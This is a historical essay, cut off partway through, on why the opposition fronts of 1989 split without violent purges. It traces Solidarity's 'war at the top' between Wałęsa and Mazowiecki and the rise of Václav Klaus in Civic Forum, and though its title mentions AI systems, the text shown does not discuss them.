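# How the opposition fronts of 1989 divided without violent purges, and whether AI systems could do the same

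## What the opposition fronts of 1989 were, and why peaceful division needs explaining

Between the spring of 1989 and the summer of 1990, communist parties lost their monopoly of power in six European states allied to the Soviet Union: Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. In most of these countries the challenge came from an umbrella movement, or front, whose members had little in common beyond wanting the communists out. Solidarity in Poland had begun as a trade union. Civic Forum in the Czech lands and its Slovak counterpart, Public Against Violence, came together within days in November 1989. East Germany had New Forum, and Bulgaria had the Union of Democratic Forces. Almost all of these fronts split into competing parties within two or three years. The former allies traded insults, ran against one another and removed one another from office, but with few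 exceptions they did not jail or kill one another.

The Soviet Union had installed the communist governments after the Second World War, and they owned or directed nearly the whole economy. The sociologist Jeff Goodwin argues in *Owners, Rulers, and Rebels* that this fusion of state and economy gave very different people the same opponent. In a market economy, someone who loses a job may blame an employer, a foreign competitor or bad luck. Under central planning, the state set wages, stocked the shops and ran the police, so a dispute in a Polish shipyard tended to become a dispute with the party, and then with Moscow, which backed it. The governments also refused to tolerate even mild reformers, which pushed many reformers towards people who wanted to end the whole system.

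The fronts had to be loose because a tightly organised opposition party would have been an easy target for the secret police. Even Solidarity, the best organised of the movements, lost roughly four-fifths of its members under martial law, which the Polish government imposed in December 1981. Goodwin notes how many groups called themselves a "forum". Civic Forum included both Petr Uhl, a neo-Trotskyist, and Václav Benda, a deeply conservative Catholic.

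In Poland and Hungary, where the opposition was comparatively well organised, the communists negotiated the terms of political change with it in formal "round-table" talks and gave up power. In East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where the opposition was weaker, they gave way only after huge demonstrations and strikes.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6 February 1989 | Round table talks open in Warsaw |
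| 4 April 1989 | The Polish government and Solidarity agree to legalise Solidarity and hold a partly free election |
| June 1989 | Solidarity wins every lower-house seat open to it and 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate |
| 24 August 1989 | Tadeusz Mazowiecki of Solidarity becomes prime minister |
| 18 September 1989 | Hungary's communists and most of the opposition groups sign a round table agreement |
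| 9 November 1989 | East Germany opens the Berlin Wall |
| 10 November 1989 | Bulgaria's communists remove their leader, Todor Zhivkov |
| 17 November to 29 December 1989 | Protests and a general strike end communist rule in Czechoslovakia; Václav Havel of Civic Forum becomes president |
| 16 to 25 December 1989 | An uprising with heavy shooting topples Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania; soldiers execute him |
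| March to June 1990 | East Germany, Hungary, Romania, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria hold multi-party elections |
| 27 October 1991 | Poland holds its first entirely free parliamentary election |

Poland went first and finished last because the round table had reserved most of the lower house for the communists and their partners.

### Negative coalitions

Political scientists call an alliance a negative coalition when its members agree on whom to remove from power but not on what should follow. Robert Dix used the idea in 1984 to explain why some revolutionary movements in Latin America won and others lost. The winners, Dix argued, had united different classes in rejecting the regime. According to the sociologist Jack Goldstone's essay *Revolutions*, Dix had suggested in *The Varieties of Revolution* (1983) that recent revolutions, including those in Cuba, Nicaragua and Iran, relied less on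 peasants and more on city crowds than the classic ones had.

The best evidence on the makeup of a negative coalition comes from city crowds in Ukraine, fifteen years after the fall of the Berlin Wall. In the Orange Revolution of November 2004 to January 2005, up to a million people filled the centre of Kyiv to demand that the authorities annul a falsified presidential election and that Leonid Kuchma's government leave office. In *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution*, the political scientist Mark Beissinger (2013) used two surveys. Ukrainian sociologists interviewed 1,801 adults in March 2005, and 18.6 percent of them had both protested and voted for the Orange candidate, Viktor Yushchenko. An earlier survey of 2,044 adults, from mid-December 2004, put the Orange protesters at 13.6 percent.

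These protesters disagreed about nearly everything a government would have to decide. Thirty-four percent said Ukraine needed a multi-party system, 38 percent said it did not, and the rest did not know. A bare majority wanted a mixed economy, while almost a quarter wanted to return to central planning. Just over half opposed selling off large state enterprises. On foreign policy, 46 percent looked to the West, 22 percent to Russia and its neighbours, and a third to neither. Beissinger then used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to sort 247 of the protesters by the pattern of their answers to nine such questions. The three resulting groups, about equal in size, were nationalists who favoured the market, nationalists who opposed it, and socialists. On a scale from 1 to 10, the groups gave Kuchma average marks of 1.7, 1.8 and 1.7 respectively.

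Besides disliking Kuchma, most of the protesters shared a language. About 92 percent called Ukrainian their native language, against 31 percent of the revolution's opponents, and Beissinger thinks that common language and identity did much to hold the crowd together. The March survey also relied on what people said about themselves after their side had won, and some made their record look better than it was. Beissinger estimates that such misreporting affected no more than 10 to 12 percent of the sample, too little to change the finding that the protesters lacked a shared programme.

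Beissinger concludes that instability after victory is probably built into revolutions of this type. Organisers who need hundreds of thousands of people in a square within days cannot choose who comes or teach them a common doctrine, and the quickest way to draw a crowd is to focus on what everybody opposes. Once Kuchma's side had lost, the Orange leaders quarrelled, their supporters drifted back to their separate electoral camps, and the politicians removed by the revolution later won back office in elections. In a shorter account for a general audience, Beissinger adds that such revolutions tend to return to authoritarian rule unless they have extraordinary leadership and strong incentives from abroad. The 2013 article credits such foreign incentives with helping several of the post-communist democracies to last.

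Dahlum (2023), in *Joining forces*, found evidence on the other side by coding which social groups took part in anti-regime campaigns around the world from 1900 to 2013. Campaigns that drew on many groups, such as workers, peasants and the urban middle classes, were more likely to bring down the regime and to leave more democratic institutions in both the short and the long run. The size of the protests did not account for this. Both findings can be true, since Dahlum measures who the protesters were and Beissinger measures what they wanted, and a movement of miners and professors may agree on a great deal. But Dahlum's result does count against the idea that a broad front is bound to end badly. Neither study measures how the former allies treated one another, which matters most here.

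It is hard to say how far the Ukrainian pattern holds for 1989, because Beissinger found little comparable data on the participants in other revolutions. One hint comes from the Polish election of June 1989, in which the best predictor of Solidarity's vote in a district was the share of voters who rejected a list of unopposed communist candidates. Solidarity's own organisational strength there mattered less. Goodwin, who reports this result, argues that anger at the authorities hid conflicts of interest within the opposition, which could surface once the old regime had gone.

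### Why victory is dangerous for allies

The period after a joint victory is dangerous because the allies have lost their main reason to keep their promises to one another, not just because their interests conflict, which does not produce violence by itself.

Suppose a front contains two factions, meaning organised groups that may become separate parties. In this invented example, sole control of the state is worth 100 to either faction, sharing power or taking turns is worth 50 to each, and crushing the other faction would lose the attacker 20 through disorder and reduced support. While the old regime still stands, attacking an ally lets the regime win and leaves both factions with nothing, so both do better by holding back. After the regime falls, an attacker can expect 80 (100 minus 20) instead of 50. Both factions may sincerely promise restraint, but both can see that either would gain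 by attacking. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal is hard to make because one party will later gain by breaking its promise and nobody can stop it.

Fear makes a purge more likely. A faction that expects an attack has a reason to place its own people in the police or to strike first, and its rival will read those precautions as preparation for a purge, so one can happen even if nobody wants it. In the example, once the losses from attacking rise above 50, peace becomes self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because it does better that way. Elections would also help if the loser could hope to win the next one, because shared power would then be worth more.

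Whoever took over the government of a communist state gained unusual power, for two reasons. Goodwin stresses that the army and police stayed intact in 1989, and that the ruling parties had only lost the will to use them. The state also still owned the economy, so the new government would have a say over factories, newspapers and a great many jobs. A faction that lost had good reason to worry about what the winner would do next.

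Some earlier revolutions ended with the victors purging their former allies. The Jacobins sent the Girondins and then Danton to the guillotine, the Bolsheviks jailed the Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries who had also opposed the tsar, and Khomeini's government in Iran killed or drove out leftists and liberals who had helped bring down the Shah. The revolutions of 1989 were mostly peaceful, but that may not be enough to explain why the opposition fronts divided without violent purges. On Goldstone's reading, the old regimes in France and Iran also fell with very little violence, and most of the killing came later, when the new rulers defended themselves against challengers at home and abroad.

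### A scale for what happened to former allies

People who lose power to a former ally can face anything from electoral defeat to execution. The scale below runs from the mildest treatment to the worst.

| Step | What happens to the former ally |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Electoral defeat | Loses the vote but keeps the party, personal freedom and the right to run again |
| 2. Loss of office | Loses a ministry, an editorship or another post because former allies want someone else in it |
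| 3. Legal exclusion | Cannot hold certain posts, or stand for them, under a published law or a court ruling |
| 4. State harassment | Faces surveillance, police searches, selective investigations or leaks from secret files, but remains free and can still compete |
| 5. Imprisonment | Goes to jail or into forced exile, or sees the party banned by force |
| 6. Killing | Dies by execution, by assassination or in an armed attack by another faction |

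A violent purge is the killing, jailing, exile or forcible banning of former allies by those who took power with them (steps 5 and 6). Crowd violence counts if the people in office called the crowd out. A prison sentence for an ordinary crime does not count if the courts would have treated a government supporter the same way, though this is sometimes hard to establish. The steps are only roughly in order, since a lifelong ban from public office may do more to end a career than a week in a cell.

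The victims must also be former allies. The word "purge" can mislead here because it also covers the removal of the old regime's officials. Mulholland's *Revolution And The Whip Of Reaction* treats the purge of the "technicians of power", the officials who make a state run, as central to revolutions. On that view, any revolution can be expected to purge some of the old administration, and the new governments of 1990 did dismiss secret police officers. This differs from a front turning on its own members, although a law aimed at the old regime's informers could also affect a dissident whose name appeared in the files.

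### Why the cases of 1989 to 1992 are worth comparing

The communist states were very similar at the start. They shared one-party rule, a state-run economy, and a patron in Moscow that had stopped guaranteeing their survival. Yet the fronts of Poland and Czechoslovakia divided peacefully, while in Romania and in Georgia, then still a Soviet republic, the divisions turned violent. *No Other Way Out* (Goodwin, 2001) compares revolutionary movements within a single region because traits that neighbouring societies share cannot explain why their paths diverged. The explanation for the contrast should therefore be something on which the countries differed. Goodwin also warns against studying only successes, since conditions found in every success may be just as common among failures. This report includes Romania and Georgia to guard against that mistake.

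Comparing countries within the region cannot reveal a condition they all shared, such as Moscow's restraint, even if it lowered the risk of a purge everywhere. Detecting that requires a comparison with places like Iran. The cases were also not independent, because the oppositions watched one another and copied what worked. And the violent cases differ from the peaceful ones in several ways. Georgia had been part of the Soviet Union, and Ceaușescu's Romania had been more distant from Moscow than the other allies were. With so few countries, it will often be impossible to tell which differences explain the violence.

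## Poland: Solidarity divides and its leaders run against each other

The Polish front grew out of a trade union and an election campaign. In December 1988 Lech Wałęsa, the electrician who chaired Solidarity, gathered writers, scholars, lawyers and opposition activists into a Citizens' Committee. After the round table opened part of parliament to competition, the union's leaders had the committee run the campaign, and union branches joined with farmers, Catholic clubs and parish groups to found local committees across the country. Słodkowska estimates in *U progu zmiany ustrojowej*, an edition of transcripts from that year, that at least 150,000 people volunteered. In June 1989 the committees' candidates won all 161 seats they could contest in the 460-seat Sejm, the lower house, and 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate.

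The argument over who controlled this organisation began on 17 June 1989, the day before the second round of voting, when the union's national executive voted 19 to 4 to dissolve the 49 provincial committees and hand their property to the union's regional boards. Local committees could carry on, but without the name Solidarity. Union officials worried that people were joining the committees instead of the union, whose membership was recovering slowly, and that each region would end up with two rival authorities. Five days later, at a meeting in Warsaw, committee members from around the country protested. Wałęsa stood by the decision but apologised for how the executive had made it. Jarosław Kaczyński, one of the executive's secretaries, said that Solidarity did not want to create a "superparty". Most regions kept the committees' offices open anyway, usually with the local union's help.

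Władysław Frasyniuk, who led the union in Wrocław, was among the committees' fiercest opponents that summer. A year later he helped lead the group that wanted to build a political movement on them. Such reversals suggest that people judged the committees largely by who was likely to control them.

### How the break came

In August 1989 Wałęsa pushed through the appointment of Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Catholic journalist who advised the union, as prime minister, and expected to influence him. Mazowiecki promised not to be a "painted" prime minister, or figurehead. Many people took this as a message to the communists, whose generals kept the defence and interior ministries until mid-1990. *Wybory prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej w Toruniu w 1990 r* (Witwicki 2008), a study of the presidential election in Toruń, argues that the words turned out to be aimed more at Wałęsa.

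Their first open clash was over *Tygodnik Solidarność*, the union's weekly. Mazowiecki had edited it until he took office and had wanted to pass it to somebody else, but in September Wałęsa made Kaczyński editor. Under Kaczyński, the previously friendly weekly began to attack the government for being too slow. *„Wojna na górze” i rozpad obozu solidarnościowego*, a Polish state teaching text from Zintegrowana Platforma Edukacyjna, recounts that one contributor, Piotr Wierzbicki, sorted Solidarity's leaders into Mazowiecki's "retinue", Wałęsa's "court" and a "family". The family was the circle of the labour minister Jacek Kuroń, the newspaper editor Adam Michnik and Bronisław Geremek, who led Solidarity's members of parliament.

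In February 1990 Wałęsa put Zdzisław Najder, just back from exile, in charge of the Citizens' Committee, and Najder brought in people from other political camps. Geremek and Zbigniew Bujak, a leader of the underground union in the 1980s, had been running the committee and saw the appointment as an attempt to push them aside. In March Wałęsa demanded that the committee's secretary, Henryk Wujec, account for its money. Most speakers at the meeting, including the prime minister, opposed him. Wałęsa then asked Wujec to resign, and Wujec answered that the committee had elected him and that Wałęsa had no right to fire him. According to *Letter From Poland* (1991), an account sympathetic to Wałęsa, the committee had no statute, so it was largely unclear who had the right to do what. Wujec was no longer secretary by the first week of June.

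By then Wałęsa was openly seeking the presidency, which General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who had imposed martial law, held under the round table deal. Kaczyński announced Wałęsa's candidacy on 7 April, and later that month the union re-elected Wałęsa as chairman with 77 percent of the delegates' votes. But his opponents were weak, The Nation's *Poland’s Perón?* reported, and the union claimed no more than a fifth of the nearly 10 million members it had nine years earlier. The government's economic programme had cut real wages by more than a third since January, and 300,000 people had lost their jobs. Wałęsa told the union's congress that an ordinary union would have had to call a general strike. But he supported the programme himself, so he had to find something else to attack.

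On 12 May Kaczyński and his allies founded the Centre Agreement, a party that included small right-wing groups as well as free-market liberals from Gdańsk. The next day Wałęsa told the Citizens' Committee that he was ending the holiday from politics he had begun when Mazowiecki became prime minister. "If there is peace at the top, there is war at the bottom," he said, and urged his listeners to fight. In June he told *Gazeta Wyborcza*, the daily that the opposition had started for the 1989 campaign, that he would provoke "a war at the top", which is still the Polish name for the whole conflict.

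By now, no rival party was strong enough to benefit at the polls if Solidarity split. In the local elections at the end of May, Solidarity's candidates won more than 40 percent of the vote, and the next party won 7 percent. The communist party had dissolved itself in January, and its successor, Social Democracy of the Republic of Poland, won almost nothing.

On 4 June Wałęsa tried to fire Michnik, the editor of *Gazeta Wyborcza*, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Walesa Moves Signal Rift In Solidarity Leadership*. According to *Letter From Poland*, he only suggested that the newspaper stop using Solidarity's emblem. Michnik refused to give up his post or the emblem.

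The committee met in Warsaw on 24 June. Sixty-three leading members, including Geremek, Michnik, Bujak and Kuroń, had signed a letter calling for it to be dissolved. *Operation Belvedere* (Piérot 1990), an article in the French Communist newspaper *L'Humanité*, quotes Frasyniuk's charge that Wałęsa had turned the committee into a "court for a despot". Wałęsa accused two old colleagues of "high treason". Michnik told his opponents that if he was a crypto-communist, they were pigs. The 63 then walked out before the committee voted on their motion. According to *Letter From Poland*, this was a blunder because they overestimated Wałęsa's hold over the enlarged committee and could have won the vote.

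Six days later most delegates from the local committees rejected Bujak's plan for a federal civic movement and sided with Wałęsa, which left Wałęsa's opponents without an organisation. On 16 July some 60 or 70 politicians and members of parliament from their side founded the Citizens' Movement for Democratic Action (ROAD, from its Polish initials), with Bujak and Frasyniuk as joint leaders. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Poland's Solidarity Splits*, they had wanted to turn the committees into a pro-government party, which could have won the elections due by the next spring. Wałęsa had behaved like an autocrat in stopping them, but he also prevented one faction from taking over the whole electoral organisation.

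Wałęsa's dismissals had limited effect. He could replace the editor of a union-owned weekly, but he could not remove Michnik from Gazeta Wyborcza. Wujec, Michnik and Geremek also had seats in parliament, which a union chairman could not take away. The people he pushed aside therefore kept a large daily paper, their seats and the friendship of the prime minister, and could reasonably hope to do well with a party of their own. On the six-step scale, Wujec's removal counts as loss of office (step 2), and nothing worse happened to any of the 63 that summer.

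The two sides carried on much of the rest of their fight in newspapers, and neither side's were fair. Applebaum (1990) complained in *When Old Friends Fall Out* that *Gazeta Wyborcza* had reported Wałęsa's insults at the June meeting at length but its own side's insults only at the end.

### What the two sides wanted

| Question | Wałęsa and the Centre Agreement | Mazowiecki and ROAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
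| Pace of change | Faster, since the round table deal had outlived its purpose | Gradual, keeping to the deal until new elections |
| Former communists | Remove Jaruzelski at once and clear the remnants of the old system out of public life | Draw a "thick line" under the past and treat former communists as equals |
| The citizens' committees | Keep them out of the government's hands and let competing parties form | Make them a broad movement behind the government |
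| Religion | A Catholic and conservative Poland | A secular state, wary of nationalism and clerical power |
| Next president | A quick vote in parliament | A popular vote later in the year |

Wałęsa's supporters thought the round table agreement had become a trap. When Solidarity signed it, communists ruled everywhere else in the region. By the spring of 1990 a dissident was president of Czechoslovakia, while Poland still had Jaruzelski as president and a Sejm in which the agreement had given the communists and their old partners 65 percent of the seats. Kaczyński told The Christian Science Monitor that the government's small steps were not working and that the slow pace "threatens to destabilize the political arrangement". In the same article, the columnist Kostek Gebert said the government had the people's trust but no democratic mandate, so it had to let people be heard who would normally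 be in opposition.

In *Why I Shall Vote for Lech Walesa*, the journalist Radek Sikorski (1990) put the case more bluntly to British readers. He called the choice one between "the oaf" and "the invalid", and backed Wałęsa, the oaf. He complained that Mazowiecki never answered critics, let anonymous committees take decisions for him, and had let ministers keep their special clinics and cheap flats. He saw some truth in every charge against Wałęsa, including that he was vain, manipulative and dictatorial. But he argued that Poland had to privatise thousands of firms within months, and that Wałęsa could persuade people to put up with the pain. He added that the presidency was largely ceremonial, and its holder would most likely find himself "institutionally tamed". This may help explain why the losers could accept defeat, since the danger from a rival's victory depends on what the office allows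 the winner to do.

*Letter From Poland* also makes a complaint about class. It describes Mazowiecki's backers as a tight circle of journalists and writers who had won strategic posts and relied on informal deals, and it accuses Western reporters of copying their contempt for Wałęsa, a shipyard worker. After the election, one of Mazowiecki's leading supporters did say that the Polish electorate had proved unworthy of a democratic regime.

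The case for Mazowiecki rested on law and on the fragility of the economic reforms. Baranczak (1990), a poet who had visited Poland that May, saw Wałęsa's slogan of "acceleration" as mostly a way to win popularity by stirring up a thirst for revenge on the "Reds". He argued that the government had signed an agreement and had to honour it until new elections. Throwing elected deputies out of the Sejm, seizing the former communist party's property by decree or barring every former communist from politics, as some proposed, would mean lawlessness and the virtual end of democracy. Jan Lityński, an adviser to Kuroń, said Poles were bearing the reforms only because they trusted the government, and worried that nationalism might fill the gap if Solidarity broke up into dozens of groups.

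Michnik went further. In an article quoted in *The 1990 Presidential Election in Poland* (Szulkin, 1993), he warned that a President Wałęsa might give central Europe its first "Peronist type of regime", after Juan Perón, the general who ruled Argentina as a populist strongman. Wałęsa's camp talked of a leftist plot to protect the communists. Each side portrayed the other as an imminent threat to Polish democracy. Such fears can set off a purge, but in Poland the two sides expressed them in editorials and election posters.

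Several observers at the time thought the two sides disagreed less than their language suggested. Applebaum saw a battle over style in which both sides behaved a little like the communists they had replaced. She thought Wałęsa's "speeding up" meant skipping democratic procedure, while the intellectuals hid the government's faults from the public. In *Poland Chooses*, an exchange published shortly before the vote, the left-wing journalist Daniel Singer and the historian Lawrence Goodwyn agreed that the economy was not the real issue. Singer argued that Wałęsa and Mazowiecki both wanted a quick move to capitalism, and that Wałęsa had switched to attacking the old communist managers because that was popular. Goodwyn took the public's anger more seriously. He argued that millions of Poles saw the same officials in the same offices every day, and that Mazowiecki had made a critical error in keeping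 them there.

Most of the proposals for exclusion that politicians debated in 1990 concerned these former communists, not fellow members of Solidarity. Wałęsa presented Solidarity's split as natural and useful. The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *Cracks in Solidarity* (1990) agreed that two parties criticising each other might speed up democracy's growth, but expressed concern about disunity during an economic crisis.

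### The presidential election of 1990

Catholic clergy tried three times to prevent a contest. They brought the rivals together on 7 July and again on 31 August. At the second meeting, Mazowiecki offered to support a compromise candidate if Wałęsa would stand aside, but Wałęsa refused. A last attempt on 18 September, with Cardinal Józef Glemp, the head of the Polish church, also failed.

By then the two camps were arguing over how Poland should choose its president. In July the Centre Agreement had started a petition for Jaruzelski to resign and for parliament to elect a successor. ROAD wanted a popular vote, and got it. On 21 September the Sejm cut short its own term and Jaruzelski's, and the first round of the election took place on 25 November. Candidates needed 100,000 signatures, and Wałęsa's staff collected 650,000. He had held more than a hundred meetings with voters before Mazowiecki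 entered the race on 4 October.

One October poll put Mazowiecki ahead by 42 percent to 33, but his campaign was poor. Although the state controlled television, his staff made little use of it. He spoke so gloomily that supporters in Toruń held up a banner asking him to smile more. His advertisements showed Wałęsa with an axe, cutting Poland off from western Europe. Wałęsa's team responded with a cartoon in which he used the axe to chop through the "thick line" and chase away red spiders.

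Szulkin reports that people at Wałęsa's campaign meetings repeatedly demanded a purge of Jews from the government, and on several occasions shouted "Jews to the gas". Mazowiecki and several of his allies were rumoured to be Jewish. This demand was the closest anyone in the campaign came to calling for a purge of former allies. Wałęsa did not take it up, but he did little to silence it. He denied being an antisemite but also boasted of being a hundred percent Polish, and his staff kept quiet about the shouting.

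| Candidate | Background | First round, 25 November | Second round, 9 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lech Wałęsa | Chairman of Solidarity, backed by the Centre Agreement | 6,569,889 (39.96%) | 10,622,696 (74.25%) |
| Stanisław Tymiński | Businessman back from Canada and Peru | 3,797,605 (23.10%) | 3,683,098 (25.75%) |
| Tadeusz Mazowiecki | Prime minister, backed by ROAD | 2,973,264 (18.08%) | |
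| Włodzimierz Cimoszewicz | Candidate of the successor party | 1,514,025 (9.21%) | |
| Roman Bartoszcze | Polish Peasant Party | 1,176,175 (7.15%) | |
| Leszek Moczulski | Anti-communist from outside Solidarity | 411,516 (2.50%) | |
| Turnout | | 60.63% | 53.40% |

Almost nobody had expected Tymiński to beat the prime minister. Tymiński had belonged to neither the communist party nor Solidarity, blamed both Wałęsa and Mazowiecki for the fall in living standards, and promised the first improvements within a month. Mazowiecki announced his resignation the day after the vote and left office in January.

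Tymiński's success brought the former allies back together within a week. Solidarity's parliamentary club endorsed Wałęsa on 28 November, ROAD on 1 December and Mazowiecki himself on 2 December, without enthusiasm. Wałęsa gained four million votes between the rounds. State television, meanwhile, broadcast allegations that Tymiński had beaten his wife and children, and he later won a defamation case over them. This was the campaign's roughest use of a state institution, and it targeted an outsider whom both wings of Solidarity feared.

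Wałęsa's new prime minister, Jan Krzysztof Bielecki, was another free-market liberal and changed little. This fits Singer's view that the two leaders had never disagreed much about the economy. Their voters did disagree about it. Szulkin analysed a national survey from the week before the first round. Among professionals, intellectuals and senior managers, 45 percent intended to vote for Mazowiecki, while manual workers preferred even Tymiński to him. Nearly half of small-business owners supported Wałęsa. Wałęsa's voters went to mass more often than other voters and were more likely to want compulsory religious teaching and a complete ban on abortion. Mazowiecki's voters were the most willing to accept unemployment for the sake of reform. The survey underestimated Wałęsa's vote by about 6 points and overestimated Mazowiecki's by about 5, so the differences between groups are more reliable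 than the totals. These differences resemble the divisions Beissinger found among the protesters in Kyiv.

### Fragmentation, defeat and reunion

More than a hundred parties and smaller groups contested the parliamentary election of October 1991, but only 43 percent of voters turned out. According to Country Studies' *Parliamentary Elections of October 1991*, 29 parties won seats, and a majority would have required at least five of them. The Democratic Union, which ROAD had helped to found that May, came first with less than 15 percent of the vote. The Christian Science Monitor's *Polish Vote Signals Deep Fragmentation* reported that many political leaders treated their first free election as a tragedy.

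The electoral law did little to keep small parties out. According to the ACE Project, an online reference on elections, the stronger a party thought it was when deputies chose the law, the less it liked pure proportional representation, but most parties had no idea how they would do and preferred it as the safer rule. The law divided 391 seats among 37 districts in close proportion to votes, with no minimum share of the vote. The other 69 seats went to parties that won at least 5 percent of the vote nationally or seats in at least five districts. A later Polish study, *Przyczyny fragmentacji Sejmu RP I kadencji (1991-1993)*, recalculated the result with the other common formulas for turning votes into seats and found that the Sejm would still have been badly fragmented. The study compared formulas, though, and a minimum share of the vote works differently, as the next election showed.

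No government lasted long in this Sejm. Jan Olszewski's government fell in June 1992, hours after his interior minister sent parliament lists of alleged secret police informers (Poboży, 2020, *Wojna o pamięć*). Hanna Suchocka's government lost a vote of confidence in May 1993, and Wałęsa then dissolved parliament.

Before leaving, the deputies changed the electoral law so that a party needed 5 percent of the national vote to enter the Sejm and a coalition 8 percent. The new counting formula also favoured large parties. Some of the parties that voted for these rules won no seats under them. In September 1993 the successor party's alliance, the Democratic Left Alliance, won 20.4 percent of the vote and the Polish Peasant Party 15.4 percent. Together they held 66 percent of the seats with about 36 percent of the vote. Another 34 percent of votes went to parties that won no seats, most of them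 on the right and many with roots in Solidarity. The union's own list got 4.9 percent, just below the threshold. Four years after losing almost every seat open to competition, the former communists had returned to government through an election.

The new rule gave the losing parties a strong reason to reconcile, because two parties with 4 percent each got no seats, while a joint list with the same voters would have won some. They still could not agree on a candidate for the 1995 presidential election, partly because they were bitterly divided over Wałęsa, who narrowly lost to Aleksander Kwaśniewski of the successor party. In 1996 Marian Krzaklewski, who had succeeded Wałęsa as head of the union, brought the union and many of the small parties together in an alliance called Solidarity Electoral Action.

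In September 1997 the alliance won 33.8 percent of the vote and 201 seats. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *The 1997 Parliamentary Elections In Poland*, Krzysztof Jasiewicz pointed out that this was hardly a surge in support. The alliance received a little over 4 million votes, about as many as its member parties had won separately in 1991 and 1993. The difference was that those parties no longer competed with one another. The left gained votes compared with 1993 but lost power because its partner, the Peasant Party, collapsed.

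The alliance still needed a partner for a majority and found one in the Freedom Union, the party of the old Solidarity intellectuals and a descendant of ROAD. The two wings of the movement, which had split in 1990, were again in one government, with Jerzy Buzek from the union's side as prime minister and Leszek Balcerowicz, Mazowiecki's finance minister, as his deputy. Neither Wałęsa nor Mazowiecki could have planned for this during the war at the top, so it cannot explain why they held back then. But a faction that jails its rivals also loses them as partners, which the politicians of 1990 may not have considered. Twice within seven years the heirs of Solidarity needed each other's votes, first against Tymiński and then against the successor party. The coalition talks of 1997 were long and painful, Jasiewicz noted, but the resulting government worked fairly smoothly in its first months.

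## Czechoslovakia: Civic Forum and Public Against Violence become rival parties

The Czechoslovak fronts were a few days old when the communists began to give way to them, whereas Solidarity had been through nine years of strikes, arrests and underground newspapers by the time it entered parliament. According to the history chapter *Velvet Revolution to Velvet Divorce*, posters at the time credited the Czechoslovaks with bringing down communism in ten days, compared with ten weeks for the East Germans, ten months for the Hungarians and ten years for the Poles. On 17 November 1989 riot police attacked a student demonstration in Prague. Two days later some 300 people, from official institutions as well as dissident circles, met in a Prague theatre and founded Civic Forum, according to Český rozhlas, the Czech public radio. The same evening about 500 people founded Public Against Violence in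 Bratislava, the Slovak capital.

Czechoslovakia had two fronts because it was a federation. Civic Forum organised in the Czech republic and Public Against Violence in the Slovak republic. Each republic had its own government and parliament, under a federal government and a two-chamber Federal Assembly.

### Fronts built for protest

Under the rules Civic Forum (1989) issued on 28 November, anybody who accepted its programme and rejected one-party rule could join. Citizens could found a local forum in a town, workplace or profession without asking permission. The movement was a non-hierarchical "horizontal net" of local forums linked to a Coordinating Centre in Prague. The centre passed on information and represented the movement in talks with the state, but could not give the local forums orders.

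This design suited a protest movement. Local forums could prepare strikes and demonstrations on their own, and nobody had to agree on an economic policy first. A two-hour general strike on 27 November showed how much support the opposition had, and within two days the communists had agreed to give up their constitutional "leading role".

Civic Forum struggled once it had to govern. In *Rozděleni minulostí* (2012), the Czech historians Gjuričová, Kopeček and colleagues describe a movement whose authority rested largely on the personal standing of Václav Havel and a few other dissidents. Their move to the presidency, the ministries and parliament left a leadership vacuum. The Prague centre made more and more decisions, but no assembly of the local forums supervised it. Activists in the districts came to see it as a closed circle of intellectuals. Its leaders kept talking about democratisation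 while running the movement much as they had during the revolution.

The movement's leaders also wanted to avoid taking sides. They treated economic reform as a technical question for experts, even though Czech and federal government experts were already quarrelling over it. Several small parties in the Forum wanted it to become an open coalition of political currents. Havel and the Forum's council refused, and the district activists hardly knew these parties, most of which were based in Prague. The Forum's slogan in the 1990 campaign was that parties are for party members and the Forum is for everybody. The historian Gjuričová calls the decentralised structure "a burden" in *Czech experience with the transformation of civic movements into political parties*.

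It did not hurt Civic Forum in the June 1990 elections, when the Forum won 49.5 percent of the vote for the Czech parliament. Together with Public Against Violence, it took 87 of the 150 seats in one chamber of the Federal Assembly and 83 of 150 in the other. But beating the communists was the last large aim that everybody in the Forum shared. The two fronts' approval rating fell from 60 percent in February to 38 percent by October.

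### Klaus wins the Forum

Václav Klaus, the federal finance minister, spent that summer touring district and regional forums. He was an economist who wanted rapid privatisation and a market economy "without adjectives", and he needed an organisation that would back him. District activists complained that communist managers still ran the factories and local offices, and that Prague did nothing about it. Klaus gave them a plan for turning the Forum into a proper party in which the districts would have a say. *Rozděleni minulostí* draws on the sociologist Magdalena Hadjiisky, who found that anger at the way the Forum worked united Klaus's regional supporters, few of whom cared much about conservative ideas.

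People loudly called for a purge in these months, though of the old regime's officials. The forum in the Moravian town of Hodonín had drawn up a list of officials it considered unacceptable. In a speech on 21 August, the anniversary of the Soviet invasion of 1968, Havel declared that "our revolution is not finished". Nine days later the presidium of the Federal Assembly made it easier to dismiss state managers, and a Forum official, Jan Štern, told the council that the measure let them carry out a purge in legal form. The communist daily then printed the Forum's internal guidelines on whom to dismiss, and Havel replied that he had never called for "purges of a communist type".

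Some of this anger was directed at allies. Many of the dissidents who led the Forum had been communists until the party expelled them after 1968. In Brno, relatives of people the regime had jailed in the 1950s and activists who had lived ordinary lives under communism united against the local signatories of Charter 77, the human rights declaration that had brought the dissidents together. Some of those signatories were former party members. A campaign against the old regime's people could therefore have targeted half the Forum's leadership.

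The dismissals achieved very little. In November Petr Kučera, who led the Forum's federal deputies, complained that only Czech government ministers had used the new measure. The head of that government, Petr Pithart, was the man the radicals most often accused of being soft on communists.

On 13 October 1990 the Forum's delegates met at Hostivař, on the edge of Prague, to elect a chairman in place of the collective leadership. The council and Havel favoured Martin Palouš, a dissident, over Klaus. A third candidate, Pavel Rychetský, withdrew before the vote. Palouš's supporters argued that the leader should be someone who had resisted the old regime. Klaus told the delegates that the movement's future should start from the people below rather than a small group at the centre. He won by 115 votes to 52, a result few had expected.

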